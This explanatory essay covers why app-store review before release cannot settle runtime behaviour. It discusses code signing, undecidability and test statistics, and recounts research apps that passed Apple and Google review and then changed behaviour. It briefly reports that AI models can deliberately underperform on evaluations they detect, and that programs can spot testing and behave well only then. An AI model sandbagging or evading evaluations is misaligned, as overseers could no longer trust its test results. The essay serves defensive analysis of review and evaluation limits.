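# Why review before release fails for software whose behaviour is decided at runtime

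## What does a review before release check?

In a review before release, a store, an auditor or a regulator examines a product, and users cannot get it until it passes. One example is the review of apps for an app marketplace, or app store, an online service through which developers distribute programs to phones, tablets and computers. Apple and Google run the best-known ones, the App Store and Google Play. Both companies inspect an app before they publish it and reject it if it breaks their rules.

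Review before release suits products that do not change after inspection. After approval, however, an app can download further instructions, follow settings on its developer's server or, if it contains an AI model, produce text and code that did not exist when the reviewers looked. Part of its behaviour then depends on what happens at runtime, while the program is running, and inspection in advance cannot fully cover that part. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Apps have a much longer record than agents because Apple opened its store in 2008.

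In 2025 Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. These figures count submissions, not apps, because developers may submit an app several times before it passes and updates also need review. The store held about 2.2 million apps in all. The rejections included over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

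### From submission to the phone

Suppose a developer has written a greeting-card app that lets users pick a picture, type a message and send the card to a friend. The developer packs the code, pictures and settings into a bundle and uploads it to Apple with a description and screenshots. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require the upload to be the final version, without placeholder text or empty websites. The developer must describe new features specifically and may not leave hidden or dormant ones in the app. If the app needs a login, the developer normally supplies a demonstration account and must keep the app's server running during the review.

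Reviewers need the server because the file is often only part of the product. The card app might fetch its pictures, prices and seasonal themes from the developer's server, and reviewers see whatever it sends that day without approving a fixed copy. Some content outside the app is also reviewed. Apple's *Overview of submitting for review* mentions in-app purchases and packs of material that Apple hosts. Apple therefore reviews a pack of Christmas pictures on its own servers, but the developer can swap the same pictures on a private server without submitting anything.

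Automated tools check the upload before a person does. According to court testimony reported by Apfelpatient, a small Apple news site, an app goes through static and dynamic analysis, then a comparison with other apps in the store, then human review. Static analysis means examining code without running it. In the card app, it might find code that reads the phone's address book, even if no button in the app triggers it. It can also find calls to private operating system functions, which Apple forbids outside developers to use.

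Dynamic analysis means running the app in a test environment and watching what it does. A tester or an automatic script sends a card and records that the app contacted one server and transmitted a picture, a message and a friend's address. Static analysis can reach code that a test run never triggers, but it can't examine material the app has not yet received. Dynamic analysis shows what actually happens, including the server's part in it, but only along the paths the test took. If the app has a birthday routine and nobody in the test account has a birthday that day, the routine won't run during the test.

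Google (2016) described the same pairing for its store, where the automated analyser referred suspicious apps to a human analyst. More recently, Google has reported running over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecking apps afterwards. At Apple, a person reviews every app and every update, according to the company's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment published under European Union law. The reviewer compares the app with its description and screenshots, because scammers commonly pass malware off as a popular app. The reviewer also checks whether the app asks for sensitive data it doesn't need, according to Apple's *About App Store security*, as a greeting-card app would if it asked for the user's health records.

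The human examination is short, or at least it used to be. Cult of Mac, citing CNBC, reported that a typical one took 5 to 10 minutes and that each reviewer had a quota of 50 to 100 apps a day. Apfelpatient reported that more than 500 people handled around 100,000 apps a week, and that there were 4.8 million submissions in 2019. The yearly volume has almost doubled since then. Apple now uses AI to compare apps and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers can focus on the harder cases. If the card app passes, the approval is based on one particular file and on what the app did during the examination, given the server's state at the time.

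Code signing ties the approval to the file. Software computes a short number, called a hash, from the code, and the signer uses a secret key to produce a signature that matches only that hash. Changing a single character of the code changes the hash, so a phone can detect the alteration by recomputing the hash. All executable code on an iPhone must be signed with a certificate that Apple issued, and Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*.

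The phone keeps checking the app after installation. When the app starts, the operating system verifies the signatures of the libraries (ready-made pieces of code) it uses. It also checks each page of executable memory as it loads, to detect whether the app has been modified since it was installed or last updated, as Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes. If someone altered the installed card app so that it copied every message to a stranger, the altered code would fail this check. But a valid signature is not evidence that the code is good. If the developer had written the copying into the original app and the reviewers had missed it, the signature would still be valid.

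A sandbox limits the damage in such a case. The operating system restricts what a program can access, regardless of the program's code. The card app can open its own saved cards but not a banking app's files. Permissions are exceptions to these limits that the user grants. For example, the card app can read the contacts only after the phone's owner agrees. Because the operating system enforces both the sandbox and the permissions, they apply equally to behaviour that no reviewer saw.

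App permissions are coarse. Once the user has shared their contacts, the operating system cannot detect whether the app is using them to address a card or compile a marketing list. Apple therefore asks developers to use a picker where possible, which lets the user select one contact without giving the app the whole address book. Apple also acknowledges that the phone's protections do not guard against choices that someone tricks the user into making.

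When the developer changes the file, it needs a new submission, a new review and a new signature. Apple does not hold back bug fixes to apps already in the store over rule violations, unless the violations concern law or safety. Once Apple has approved an update, devices usually install it automatically. By Apple's count, in an average week of 2025 devices installed 46.6 billion app updates automatically, while users started 0.7 billion by hand. Someone who chose the card app once therefore relies on Apple's judgment of every later version.

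### What review catches

Many of the apps that fail are unfinished or badly described. Apple's largest category of rejections in 2025 was Performance, with 1,354,418, which covers crashes, incomplete apps, inaccurate descriptions and forbidden technical methods. Legal problems, including privacy, accounted for 495,673 rejections, and design problems, including copycats and spam, for 415,532. One submission can count under several categories. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, so for many developers the review works as a round of corrections.

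Review also stops more serious problems. In the same year Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, over 371,000 as copies, spam or otherwise misleading, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Google kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of its store and prevented over 255,000 from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Apple's identity checks may also deter some people from submitting harmful apps, which rejection counts would not show.

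The companies report these figures themselves, and the figures count only what the companies found. Measuring how well reviewers spot bad apps would also require the number of bad apps they passed. A high rejection total could reflect a very thorough review or a large number of poor submissions.

### Behaviour that comes later

The card app can pass all of these checks without deception and still do something next month that it did not do during review. Several mechanisms make this possible, and most have ordinary uses.

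The most direct method is dynamic code loading, in which the app fetches or opens more code while it is running and executes it as part of itself. The card app might download a new drawing tool this way. Apple's rules forbid apps to download code that changes their features, with a narrow exception for teaching apps, and the signature requirement helps keep unsigned code out.

An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions supplied to it as data, as a web browser does with the scripts in a web page. If the card app contains an interpreter for animated cards, the signature covers the interpreter but not new animations, which arrive later as scripts. Apple allows some software of this kind, including mini apps and games written in JavaScript, the web's scripting language, and holds the developer responsible for it.

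An app's behaviour can also change after review without any new code. Many apps check a server-side switch, a setting on the developer's server that controls which features an installed app shows. The Valentine's Day cards are in the approved file from the start and appear on 1 February, when the developer changes the setting. Switches like this let developers introduce a feature gradually or turn off a broken one, but a dishonest developer could also keep a feature off until the review is over. The server can change an app's content too, so a page that showed birthday verses during the review can later show advertisements or a payment form.

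Outside input can also recombine code already in the app. Suppose the card app has one function that reads birthdays from the contacts, another that fills in a card and a third that sends it. During the review, each ran when the tester pressed a button. Later, the server delivers a template that tells the app to read all the birthdays, then fill in and send a card for each. Apple examined the file containing all three functions, but nobody had watched them run in that order. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, because an app with 20 such functions has 3.2 million (20⁵) possible five-step sequences, even before accounting for different input data.

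An app can also generate new behaviour during use. If the card app includes an AI model, a user can ask for a rhyme about a retiring dentist, or for an animation that the model programs on the spot. A developer who plans to change a setting or deliver a script often knows what is coming, so a rule can require them to disclose it to reviewers. They can't disclose the rhyme or the animation, because neither exists when the app is approved.

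Apple has already faced this problem. In March 2026 it blocked updates to "vibe coding" apps such as Replit and Vibecode unless their developers made changes, according to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*, which cites a report by The Information. In these apps, users describe a program in plain words and an AI model writes it. An AI agent's model chooses actions as well as text and code.

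### Three promises

A person who finds the card app in the store might take its listing as a promise of any of three things. One is that nobody has altered the file. Code signing gives good assurance of this, and the phone checks the file again each time the app runs.

Another claim is that the file behaved well when Apple examined it. The review supports this for the tests Apple ran, with the account and server the reviewers used. Apple says only that it reviews apps to help ensure that they "generally operate as described" and have no obvious bugs or other notable problems.

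Users probably care most that the product will behave well once they have it, and neither the signature nor the review establishes that. Concluding it requires assuming that whatever the server sends, the app downloads or a model generates will resemble what the reviewers saw. For some apps, this assumes very little. If the card app keeps all its pictures in the file, never connects to a network and contains no interpreter, the file is almost the whole product, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about paths that nobody tested. But the approved file may be the least informative part of the product if the app takes its animations from a server and its verses from an AI model. Longer and cleverer testing helps in both cases, within limits that are partly mathematical.

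Apple concedes that its store's security measures "can never be perfect" and relies on users' reports to expose apps that hid their behaviour from reviewers. It also monitors apps after publication, and in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 for what it calls bait-and-switch, a deceptive change after approval. In its European risk assessment, Apple wrote that it does not control content within other companies' apps and that developers are responsible for risks arising inside their apps.

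## Why can closer inspection not settle what a program will do later?

The greeting-card app's behaviour on a given day is a function of three things, B(P, c, x). P is the program that Apple reviewed and signed, and c is whatever reaches the app afterwards: downloaded code, settings on the developer's server, and new pictures and scripts. The third, x, is everything that the user and the surroundings supply, such as taps on the screen, the contacts on the phone and the date.

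A review keeps P fixed, uses whatever c the server sends that day (call it c₀) and tries some values of x. If nothing goes wrong, the reviewers know that B(P, c₀, x) was acceptable for those values of x. Users need to know that B(P, c, x) will be acceptable in every situation they are likely to meet and for every c that the developer may send while the app is on their phones. Code signing ensures that users run the same P that was reviewed, but it does not fix c or x.

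Reviewers can narrow the gap by reading P more closely and trying more values of x. How much this helps depends on how much of the behaviour comes from c.

### A flawless review of an interpreter

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* describes a toy computer with only three instructions. One adds 1 to a number in memory, another subtracts 1, and the third jumps to a different line of the program if a number is zero. To add two numbers, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from the second and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. It multiplies by repeating addition, and with enough time and memory it can calculate anything a real computer can.

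Suppose the card app contains an interpreter for a language like this, so that the developer can send out animated cards as scripts. Scripts can read the contacts, because cards need addressees, and use the network, because cards need to be sent. The interpreter is a short loop that reads and carries out one instruction at a time. A reviewer could read it all in an afternoon and correctly establish that it carries out every script exactly as written.

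That reviewer knows everything about P but very little about B. The interpreter works correctly whether a script draws a snowman or copies the address book to a stranger. Evans points out that on a machine that can run any program, the program is just another part of the input, so what people normally think of as the software is now in c rather than in P.

Cohen (1987) also observed in *Computer Viruses*, an early formal study of viruses, that information used as data is not fundamentally different from information used as a program. So even if a store bans downloaded code and allows downloaded data, whether a file counts as code or data depends on what the app does with it.

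Interpreters differ, however, in how much their input can make them do. Cohen's example of a very limited one is a system that can only display files. It can't modify anything, whatever file it receives, and Cohen thought this might be enough for some mail systems. Interpreters for general programming languages such as LISP and Basic, by contrast, can run any kind of program, including viruses, even if the interpreter itself never changes. So a reviewer of an interpreter learns most from the list of things its scripts can do.

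### Missing information

Suppose two developers submit identical card apps, and their servers send identical material during the review. Afterwards, one developer sends pictures of snowmen. The other waits a month and sends the script that copies the address book. Any procedure that works only from the submissions must pass both apps or reject both. A cleverer or slower procedure would have the same problem, because the apps do not differ until after the review.

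*Execute This!*, a study by Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues of Android apps that load code while running, concludes that no analysis a store carries out in advance can determine what an app will download later. The study also found many respectable apps that loaded code for legitimate reasons, so the ability to do so is poor evidence of bad intent.

A reviewer could instead ask whether any possible c would make the app misbehave. For an interpreter with access to contacts and the network, the answer is yes for both developers' apps. Rejecting both would be safe, but users would lose animated cards. Similarly, the only provably safe policy Cohen could find against viruses was isolation, in which users exchange no information. Cohen considered this unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

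### Undecidability

Even a reviewer with complete access to an app can run into trouble. Suppose the developer hands over the whole app, including every script it will ever use, and the app never goes online. Could an automatic checker determine whether the app will ever do something forbidden?

No checker can determine what a program will do later for every program. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for all programs, whether they will eventually stop or run forever. A problem that no program can solve correctly in all cases is called undecidable. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, and showed that detecting viruses is undecidable.

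Suppose a virus detector, D, always finishes and is always correct. A program could run D on its own code and then do the opposite of D's result. If D outputs "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects a file, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists.

The problem extends well beyond one contrived program. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) had already proved a much more general result, now known as Rice's theorem. It covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No general method can tell from a program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself, and anyone can check whether a program is under a thousand lines long or contains a particular word.

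Evans connects this to Turing's result by taking any program Q and building a larger program that runs Q and then infects a file. While Q runs, a wrapper diverts anything Q writes to a temporary copy, in case Q is itself a virus. The larger program is therefore a virus exactly when Q finishes. A perfect virus detector could then determine whether any given Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument applies if the last step is to upload the address book or charge the user's bank card.

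Watching the program run doesn't solve this problem. If testers stop after a million steps, the program might have misbehaved at step 1,000,001. Cohen proved that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too.

These theorems rule out only a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. They allow one that is right about nearly all the programs developers actually submit, or one that sometimes returns "don't know", since a store can reject an app simply because nobody could establish that it was safe. *Greetz from academe* (Aycock, 2014), a humorous column for security specialists, overstated the theorems when it cited Turing and Cohen and called any attempt by Apple to sift bad software from good "a fool's errand". Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular cases. According to Cohen, any particular virus can be detected by a suitable scheme, although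 any particular scheme can be evaded by a suitable virus.

Evans also explains that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with finitely many possible states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one can simulate it to find out which. This is infeasible in practice because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits (not 81, as Evans states).

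The app that prompted Aycock's remark came from researchers at Georgia Tech, whose experiment the next section describes. Their paper, *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013), appeals to undecidability to explain why reviewers cannot be sure of finding flaws that a developer has planted. Its main point, though, is that reviewers could have tested every path through the submitted app without finding the harmful sequence of steps, because that sequence did not exist until a server triggered it after approval. Even a perfect detector of harmful sequences would have missed it, because the submitted file lacked the necessary information.

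### What 3,000 clean tests show

Most reviewers have neither a perfect detector nor a proof, so they test. Suppose testers run the card app 3,000 times, drawing a user, a phone and a card independently at random each time, and no run fails. What have they learned about the failure rate?

If each run goes wrong with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, 3,000 tests would all go well less than one time in 20.

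*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials.

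A failure rate at the 0.1% limit still produces many failures if the program runs often enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures for language models by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. If people use the card app a million times a day, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with about 1,000 bad runs every day.

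| Clean independent tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Bad runs a day at that limit, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tests can't distinguish an app that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 runs. Whether that matters depends on the failure. Leaking a thousand address books is much more serious than producing a thousand cards with the wrong font.

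Random sampling is also a slow way to search. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts barely help to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because such a record is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If skilled attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and somebody would have to measure the real rates, but the comparison favours reviewers who read the code first and then test whatever looks suspicious.

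### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n limit applies only to the mix of situations the testers sampled from. Suppose the card app's birthday routine always fails, but none of the test accounts has a friend with a birthday that day. All 3,000 test runs will pass. If 2% of real runs involve a birthday, 20,000 runs a day will fail, which is 20 times the supposed limit. The tests also have to be independent. Running one script 3,000 times on one account may teach the tester little more than running it once.

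A change in c makes the calculation even less reliable. Every test used c₀, so the number of clean tests no longer matters once the developer sends something else. The failures also cluster, so there may be no bad runs on Monday and a million on Tuesday, when a harmful setting goes live on the server. The formula for expected failures assumes independent runs under fixed conditions, as the stress-testing paper acknowledges.

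*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a common cause can mislead testers. In a numerical version, a task has two steps, each of which succeeds in 1% of attempts when tested from a fresh start. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries each step once completes the task once in 10,000 times. But if a single hidden factor, such as a server setting, decides whether both attempts succeed, the task is completed once in 100 times. Testing each step separately would show the same 1% success rate in both cases.

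The paper is mainly about tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same claim holds only for up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any stage in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

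Researchers have tried to relax such assumptions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a test set to much larger numbers of queries, but does not study what happens when the queries change. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and extends the method to test tasks that differ in distribution from real ones. Any such correction needs some information about the difference. Testers can often get this information for x from past use, for instance by counting how many cards people send on birthdays, but for c they depend on the developer, who may not know or may not want to tell them.

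A program can also look for signs that it is being tested, such as features peculiar to the test computer, and behave well whenever it finds them. A clean record then shows only how the program behaves under test, and more tests of the same kind add nothing. Poeplau and colleagues mention that others had got past Google's automated analyser by recognising the system it ran on. Kaur warns that AI models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A program can also pass a test without recognising it. Cohen described a virus that did no damage until a given date, so any test that ended before then would have missed the damage.

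### Asking the developer for a proof

Undecidability means reviewers can't always work out whether a program is safe, but they can require its developer to show that it is. Necula developed a method for this at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and described it in *Proof-Carrying Code*. Whoever will run the code publishes a safety policy, the developer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and a small program checks the proof before the code runs.

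Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, illustrate the method with an operating system that keeps a table of information about its users' programs. Each entry has a tag and a piece of data. The system runs a user's code in its own protected memory only if the code reads only that user's entry, never changes the tag, and changes the data only when the tag is not zero.

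To check this, a mechanical procedure goes through the code from the last instruction to the first and builds a logical formula. If the formula is true, every read and write in the code is permitted. The developer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The operating system recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks that the proof is a valid proof of that formula, and runs the code at full speed without monitoring it.

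Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language, which has no built-in protection. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once, and the filters ran faster than versions made safe by other methods. If an attacker changes the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer match. In the few cases where it still does, the altered code also obeys the policy, a guarantee that a code signature does not provide.

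None of this contradicts Rice's theorem. The developer has to find the proof, which is the difficult part, and checking it is then routine. The method also rejects safe programs whose developers can't supply a proof, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

Restricting the programs makes proofs easier to find. The packet filters could jump only forwards, so they had no loops and were certain to finish. If a program has loops, someone has to supply a statement that remains true on every pass through each loop. Necula and Lee generated all the proofs for their filters automatically, but they noted that full automation is impossible in general, and in 1996 they saw this as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

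A reviewer can also demand a simpler language. Wang and colleagues list type-safe languages such as Java among the possible countermeasures to their own attack, because programs written in them are immune to low-level memory errors. For the card app, Apple could require animations to use a format with only four commands: show a picture, move it, play a sound and wait. A reviewer who has checked the player for this format can conclude that no animation will ever read the contacts, including animations nobody has drawn yet. This conclusion holds for every c, which is what users need, but it covers only what the format makes impossible.

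With a general interpreter, a proof about P leaves much more unsettled. It could show that the interpreter never writes outside its own memory, whatever script it runs. But the scripts could still misuse the contacts and the network, because the app lets them use both. The store still lacks information about what later scripts will do, unless each new script must arrive with its own proof and the phone refuses to run it otherwise. Necula designed the method for computers that receive code from sources they have no reason to trust. The phone then makes the decisive check when the code arrives (a later section covers such checks), while the store chooses the policy and makes sure the checker works in advance.

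The policy has to be precise enough to express in logic. Necula and Lee give examples that concern memory, and suggest that similar policies could limit an app's use of resources. Defining what counts as malicious is much harder. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker or a trade-off that the user knowingly accepted. Some of what arrives later is also data rather than code. A proof about the card app's instructions still holds if the server swaps the birthday verses for an imitation of a bank's login page, because the same instructions display both.

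## What did researchers find when they submitted apps that could change after approval?

In 2013, two groups of researchers tested Apple's and Google's app reviews by submitting apps whose behaviour they could change from their own servers after approval. Both stores approved the apps.

### A news reader in the App Store

Wang and colleagues explain their idea with a greeting-card app like the one in the earlier examples, but the app they submitted to Apple was a news reader. They took an open-source program that fetched stories from a server and let users share them by email, and planted flaws in it so that their own server could later make the app's parts run in a new order. Apple's reviewers received a working news reader and approved it after seven days.

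The team then took steps to keep anyone else from using the app. They installed it on their test devices as soon as it appeared in the store, then withdrew it. Apple's download statistics later confirmed no other downloads. They had set the server to trigger the hidden behaviour only on the test devices, and they shut it down afterwards. They described the whole method to Apple in March 2013, five months before they published it.

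On the test phones, the app file that Apple had approved did things reviewers had not seen it do. Under both iOS 5 and iOS 6, it posted tweets and recorded video without the user's knowledge, dialled numbers, switched Bluetooth on and off, read the phone's identity numbers and crashed the Safari browser. Under iOS 5, it could also send text messages and emails and restart the phone. The newest version at the time was iOS 6.1.2, so most of these actions worked on an up-to-date phone.

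In iOS 5 an app could send a text or email without the user pressing Send. This stopped working in iOS 6 because Apple moved the message window into a separate system process that the app could not control. The change protected users from the news reader even though no reviewer had noticed anything wrong with it. The sandbox was never broken either, but it was permissive. As of iOS 6, apps needed the user's consent for only a few things, such as location, contacts and push notifications.

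The security researcher Charlie Miller had earlier got an app past Apple in a similar way. He used a bug in how iOS enforced code signing, which allowed an approved app to generate new code and run it. The method stopped working when Apple fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues wanted to show a method that was harder to fix. Their app rearranged code that Apple had already signed, so it passed the signature check.

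The researchers concluded that review before installation is ineffective on its own against such apps. They called for monitoring apps while they run, though they did not expect this to stop every such app either. Apple's reviewers arguably had a fair chance of noticing this particular app, because it contained pieces of code that the news reader never used. The researchers admit that a reviewer might have detected these pieces, but they maintain that including them was a shortcut in their version and that the method does not need it.

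### A download button on Google Play

Poeplau and colleagues barely disguised their app. It had a single screen with a download button and a log. Pressing the button fetched a file from the team's server and ran whatever code was in it. They submitted the app to Google Play in April 2013, and Google accepted it in about 90 minutes. That same month, Google forbade apps to update their own code outside the store. The server logged every request, so the team know that Google's automatic scanner, then called Bouncer, never requested the file.

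By July the app had 255 installations without any advertising, and Google had not rechecked it. Those users were in no danger because the server answered only the team's own phones, and the code it sent them only opened the web browser.

This precaution also limits what the experiment can show. The app Google approved was harmless and stayed harmless, so in a sense Google was right to approve it. We also don't know whether the scanner would have recognised a malicious file, because it never received one. The team did establish that Google would publish an app whose only real function was to run code Google hadn't seen.

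In a later experiment, described in *DyDroid* (2017), Qu, Alam and colleagues submitted an app derived from known malware, and Google rejected it. They then submitted a second app that could fetch the first one from a server, and Google approved and published it. The team kept the malware switched off at the server during the review and afterwards. One pair of apps is a small sample, but the first rejection shows that Google could recognise this malware when it was in the submitted file, so an inability to recognise it doesn't explain why the second app was approved.

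Poeplau and colleagues had made a similar comparison with antivirus programs. They uploaded a sample of PJApps, a well-known family of Android malware, to two services that run many scanners on one file. On VirusTotal, 33 of 46 scanners flagged it, and on AndroTotal all 7 did. The team then uploaded a small app that, when opened, downloaded the same sample and asked the user to install it. No scanner on either service flagged this app.

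The scanners on VirusTotal never contacted the team's server, so they could not have seen the malware. Those on AndroTotal contacted it from three internet addresses but still reported no threat. A scanner therefore has to let an app go online during a test, examine what the server returns, and attribute it to the app that requested it.

### Why honest apps load code

A store could respond by rejecting every app that can load code. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many legitimate apps do it and why.

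Poeplau and colleagues describe several ordinary reasons for apps to load additional code. Developers like to try a new version on some users before releasing it to everybody, and Google Play had no way to do this until 2013. Facebook therefore began sending updates to selected users itself in April of that year. Other apps load add-ons, such as design themes for a text-messaging app or extra levels for a game, and these often contain code as well as pictures. Several apps may also share one large library, so the phone stores only one copy.

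An app's developer usually gets the code that displays advertisements, called an advertising library, from another company. When that company improves its library, the improvement normally reaches users only when each app's developer includes it in an update. Some advertising libraries therefore update themselves.

Developers also load code at runtime to protect their apps from copying. They encrypt the app's main code and add a small program that decrypts and loads it when the app starts. *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild*, an article from the French security company Quarkslab, reports signs of protective tools in 96,169 of nearly 2.5 million Android apps, especially in finance and games. Not all of these tools load code at runtime, and the detector recognised only products it had signatures for. In Chinese app markets, up to 40% of apps used packers, the tools that encrypt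 an app's code.

*Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (2026) describes a way to keep several variants of an iPhone app in one file, select one at runtime and assemble it from separate modules. The modules are in the file from the start, so no code comes from outside.

Google does not treat dynamic code loading as a sign of bad intent either. *Dynamic Code Loading*, a page in its Android Developers guidance, advises programmers to avoid the practice "unless there is a business need" and to keep any downloaded code on servers they control.

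### How many apps do it

Poeplau and colleagues counted such apps with a static analysis tool that looked for five ways of running additional code. They applied it to 1,632 apps, chosen at random in May 2012 from those with more than a million installations on Google Play. The tool found at least one of the five in 530 apps (32.48%). It flagged 151 (9.25%) as unsafe, meaning an outsider could replace the code the app was about to load.

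| What the app's code can do | Apps | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Run a separate program, usually one that belongs to Android | 379 | not applicable |
| Ask the user to install another app | 155 | 117 |
| Load Java code from a file | 83 | 31 |
| Load machine code | 70 | 0 |
| Load code from another installed app | 13 | 13 |
| At least one of these | 530 | 151 |

The largest group by far, 379 apps, can run a separate program, but apps mostly use this function to run system programs already on the phone. Some of the 379 don't do even that and only contain general-purpose Java libraries that use the function on other kinds of computer. These findings therefore don't mean that a third of popular apps import code from outside.

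Without this group, the share falls to between 9.5% and 19.7%. At least 155 apps used one of the other four methods, since that many could ask to install another app. The upper limit of 321 is the sum of the four rows and assumes that no app used two of the methods. Even this share includes apps that load only machine code from their own package, and apps that contained a function for one of these methods but never used it.

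Loading was more common among popular apps. In the 50 most popular free apps, the tool found one of the five methods in 20 apps in November 2012 and 31 in August 2013. The number with unsafe code rose from 3 to 8, and the team confirmed each by hand.

The unsafe apps matter because their behaviour can change after approval without the developer wanting it to, so even a trustworthy developer's app may be unsafe. One was a game with between five and ten million installations. Its advertising library updated itself over an unencrypted connection and didn't check who had sent the update. Poeplau and colleagues showed that an attacker could substitute other code, which would then have all the game's permissions. The library's maker confirmed that more than 10,000 apps used it and released a corrected version within days, but each app still needed an update from its own developer.

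### Where the code comes from

Reading an app's code can show that the app is able to load more code, but often not where that code will come from, so Qu and colleagues ran the apps. They collected 58,739 apps at random from Google Play in November 2016 and found that 40,849 contained instructions for loading Java code. They installed these on a phone with a modified version of Android and used a testing tool to generate random taps. Whenever an app loaded code, the phone kept a copy, even if the app tried to delete the file afterwards. The phone also recorded which part of the app had requested the code and whether the file had come from the internet.

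The phone captured Java code in 16,768 apps. In 15,012 of them (about 90%), the code was related to advertising. A third-party library requested the code in 99.92% of the apps, while the developer's own code requested it in only 50. The person who submits an app is usually responsible for it under the store's rules but may not know what it loads, so asking developers to declare their plans would often miss this code.

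Only 27 apps ran code fetched from a remote server, and in all of them the advertising library of Baidu, a Chinese internet company, was responsible. The rest of the captured code had come with the app or was already on the phone. The true number could be higher, because random taps miss many screens and a server may send nothing on the day of the test.

Qu and colleagues also found malware in the captured files of 87 apps, several of which had around ten million downloads. In 84 of the 87, the malware was machine code that matched a single malware family, so this result depends heavily on that match being right. The team then tested whether the 91 suspicious files would still load under different conditions. With the phone's clock set to a date before the app's release, 72 loaded, and with no internet connection, only 53 did. An app may have an innocent reason to wait for a connection, but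 it is harder to think of one for checking whether its own release date has passed.

More recent figures are preliminary but look similar. In *Android of Theseus*, Mineau (2025) ran 4,957 apps that a research archive had first recorded in 2023, about 5% of them malware. Of all the apps tested, 598 (12%) loaded Java code while running, and the test captured 639 files. Mineau had expected malware to load code for spying on users but found advertising libraries instead. All but 13 files (from 8 apps) contained parts of advertising software from Facebook or Google, or of software from AppsFlyer, a company that measures the results of advertising.

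The 12% is probably too low. In the test, 3,860 of the apps started but never displayed a screen, probably because most had crashed. Of the 888 that displayed a screen, 164 (18%) loaded code.

Both measurements would miss some changes made after approval. They intercept Android's functions for loading Java code, and Qu and colleagues also covered machine code, but many apps now keep much of their logic in other forms. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 14 of the top 100 apps on Google Play use React Native, a toolkit whose apps run JavaScript. Tools such as CodePush can send new JavaScript to installed apps without a new review. These updates don't use the phone's Java loader, so neither measurement would have counted them.

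Wu and colleagues say such tools are widely used even though the large stores restrict them. They don't say how many apps receive updates this way, and they note that there is not yet a systematic way to detect the practice. The 27 apps from 2016 are therefore a poor guide to how many apps fetch new instructions of any kind today.

### Loading as evidence of malice

These counts make it possible to estimate what a store would gain by treating code loading as proof of bad intent. In Qu and colleagues' sample, 29% of apps loaded Java code. Suppose honest apps do so at this rate, every malicious app does so, and 1 app in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 1,000 apps, the store would then reject the malicious one and about 285 honest ones. The rule would do worse against real malware, since some of it carries all its code in the submitted file and would pass.

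Fetching code from a remote server is much rarer, and would be far better evidence if reviewers could see it. But a deceptive app can avoid fetching anything during the review. Google's scanner didn't press the download button even in an app with few other buttons.

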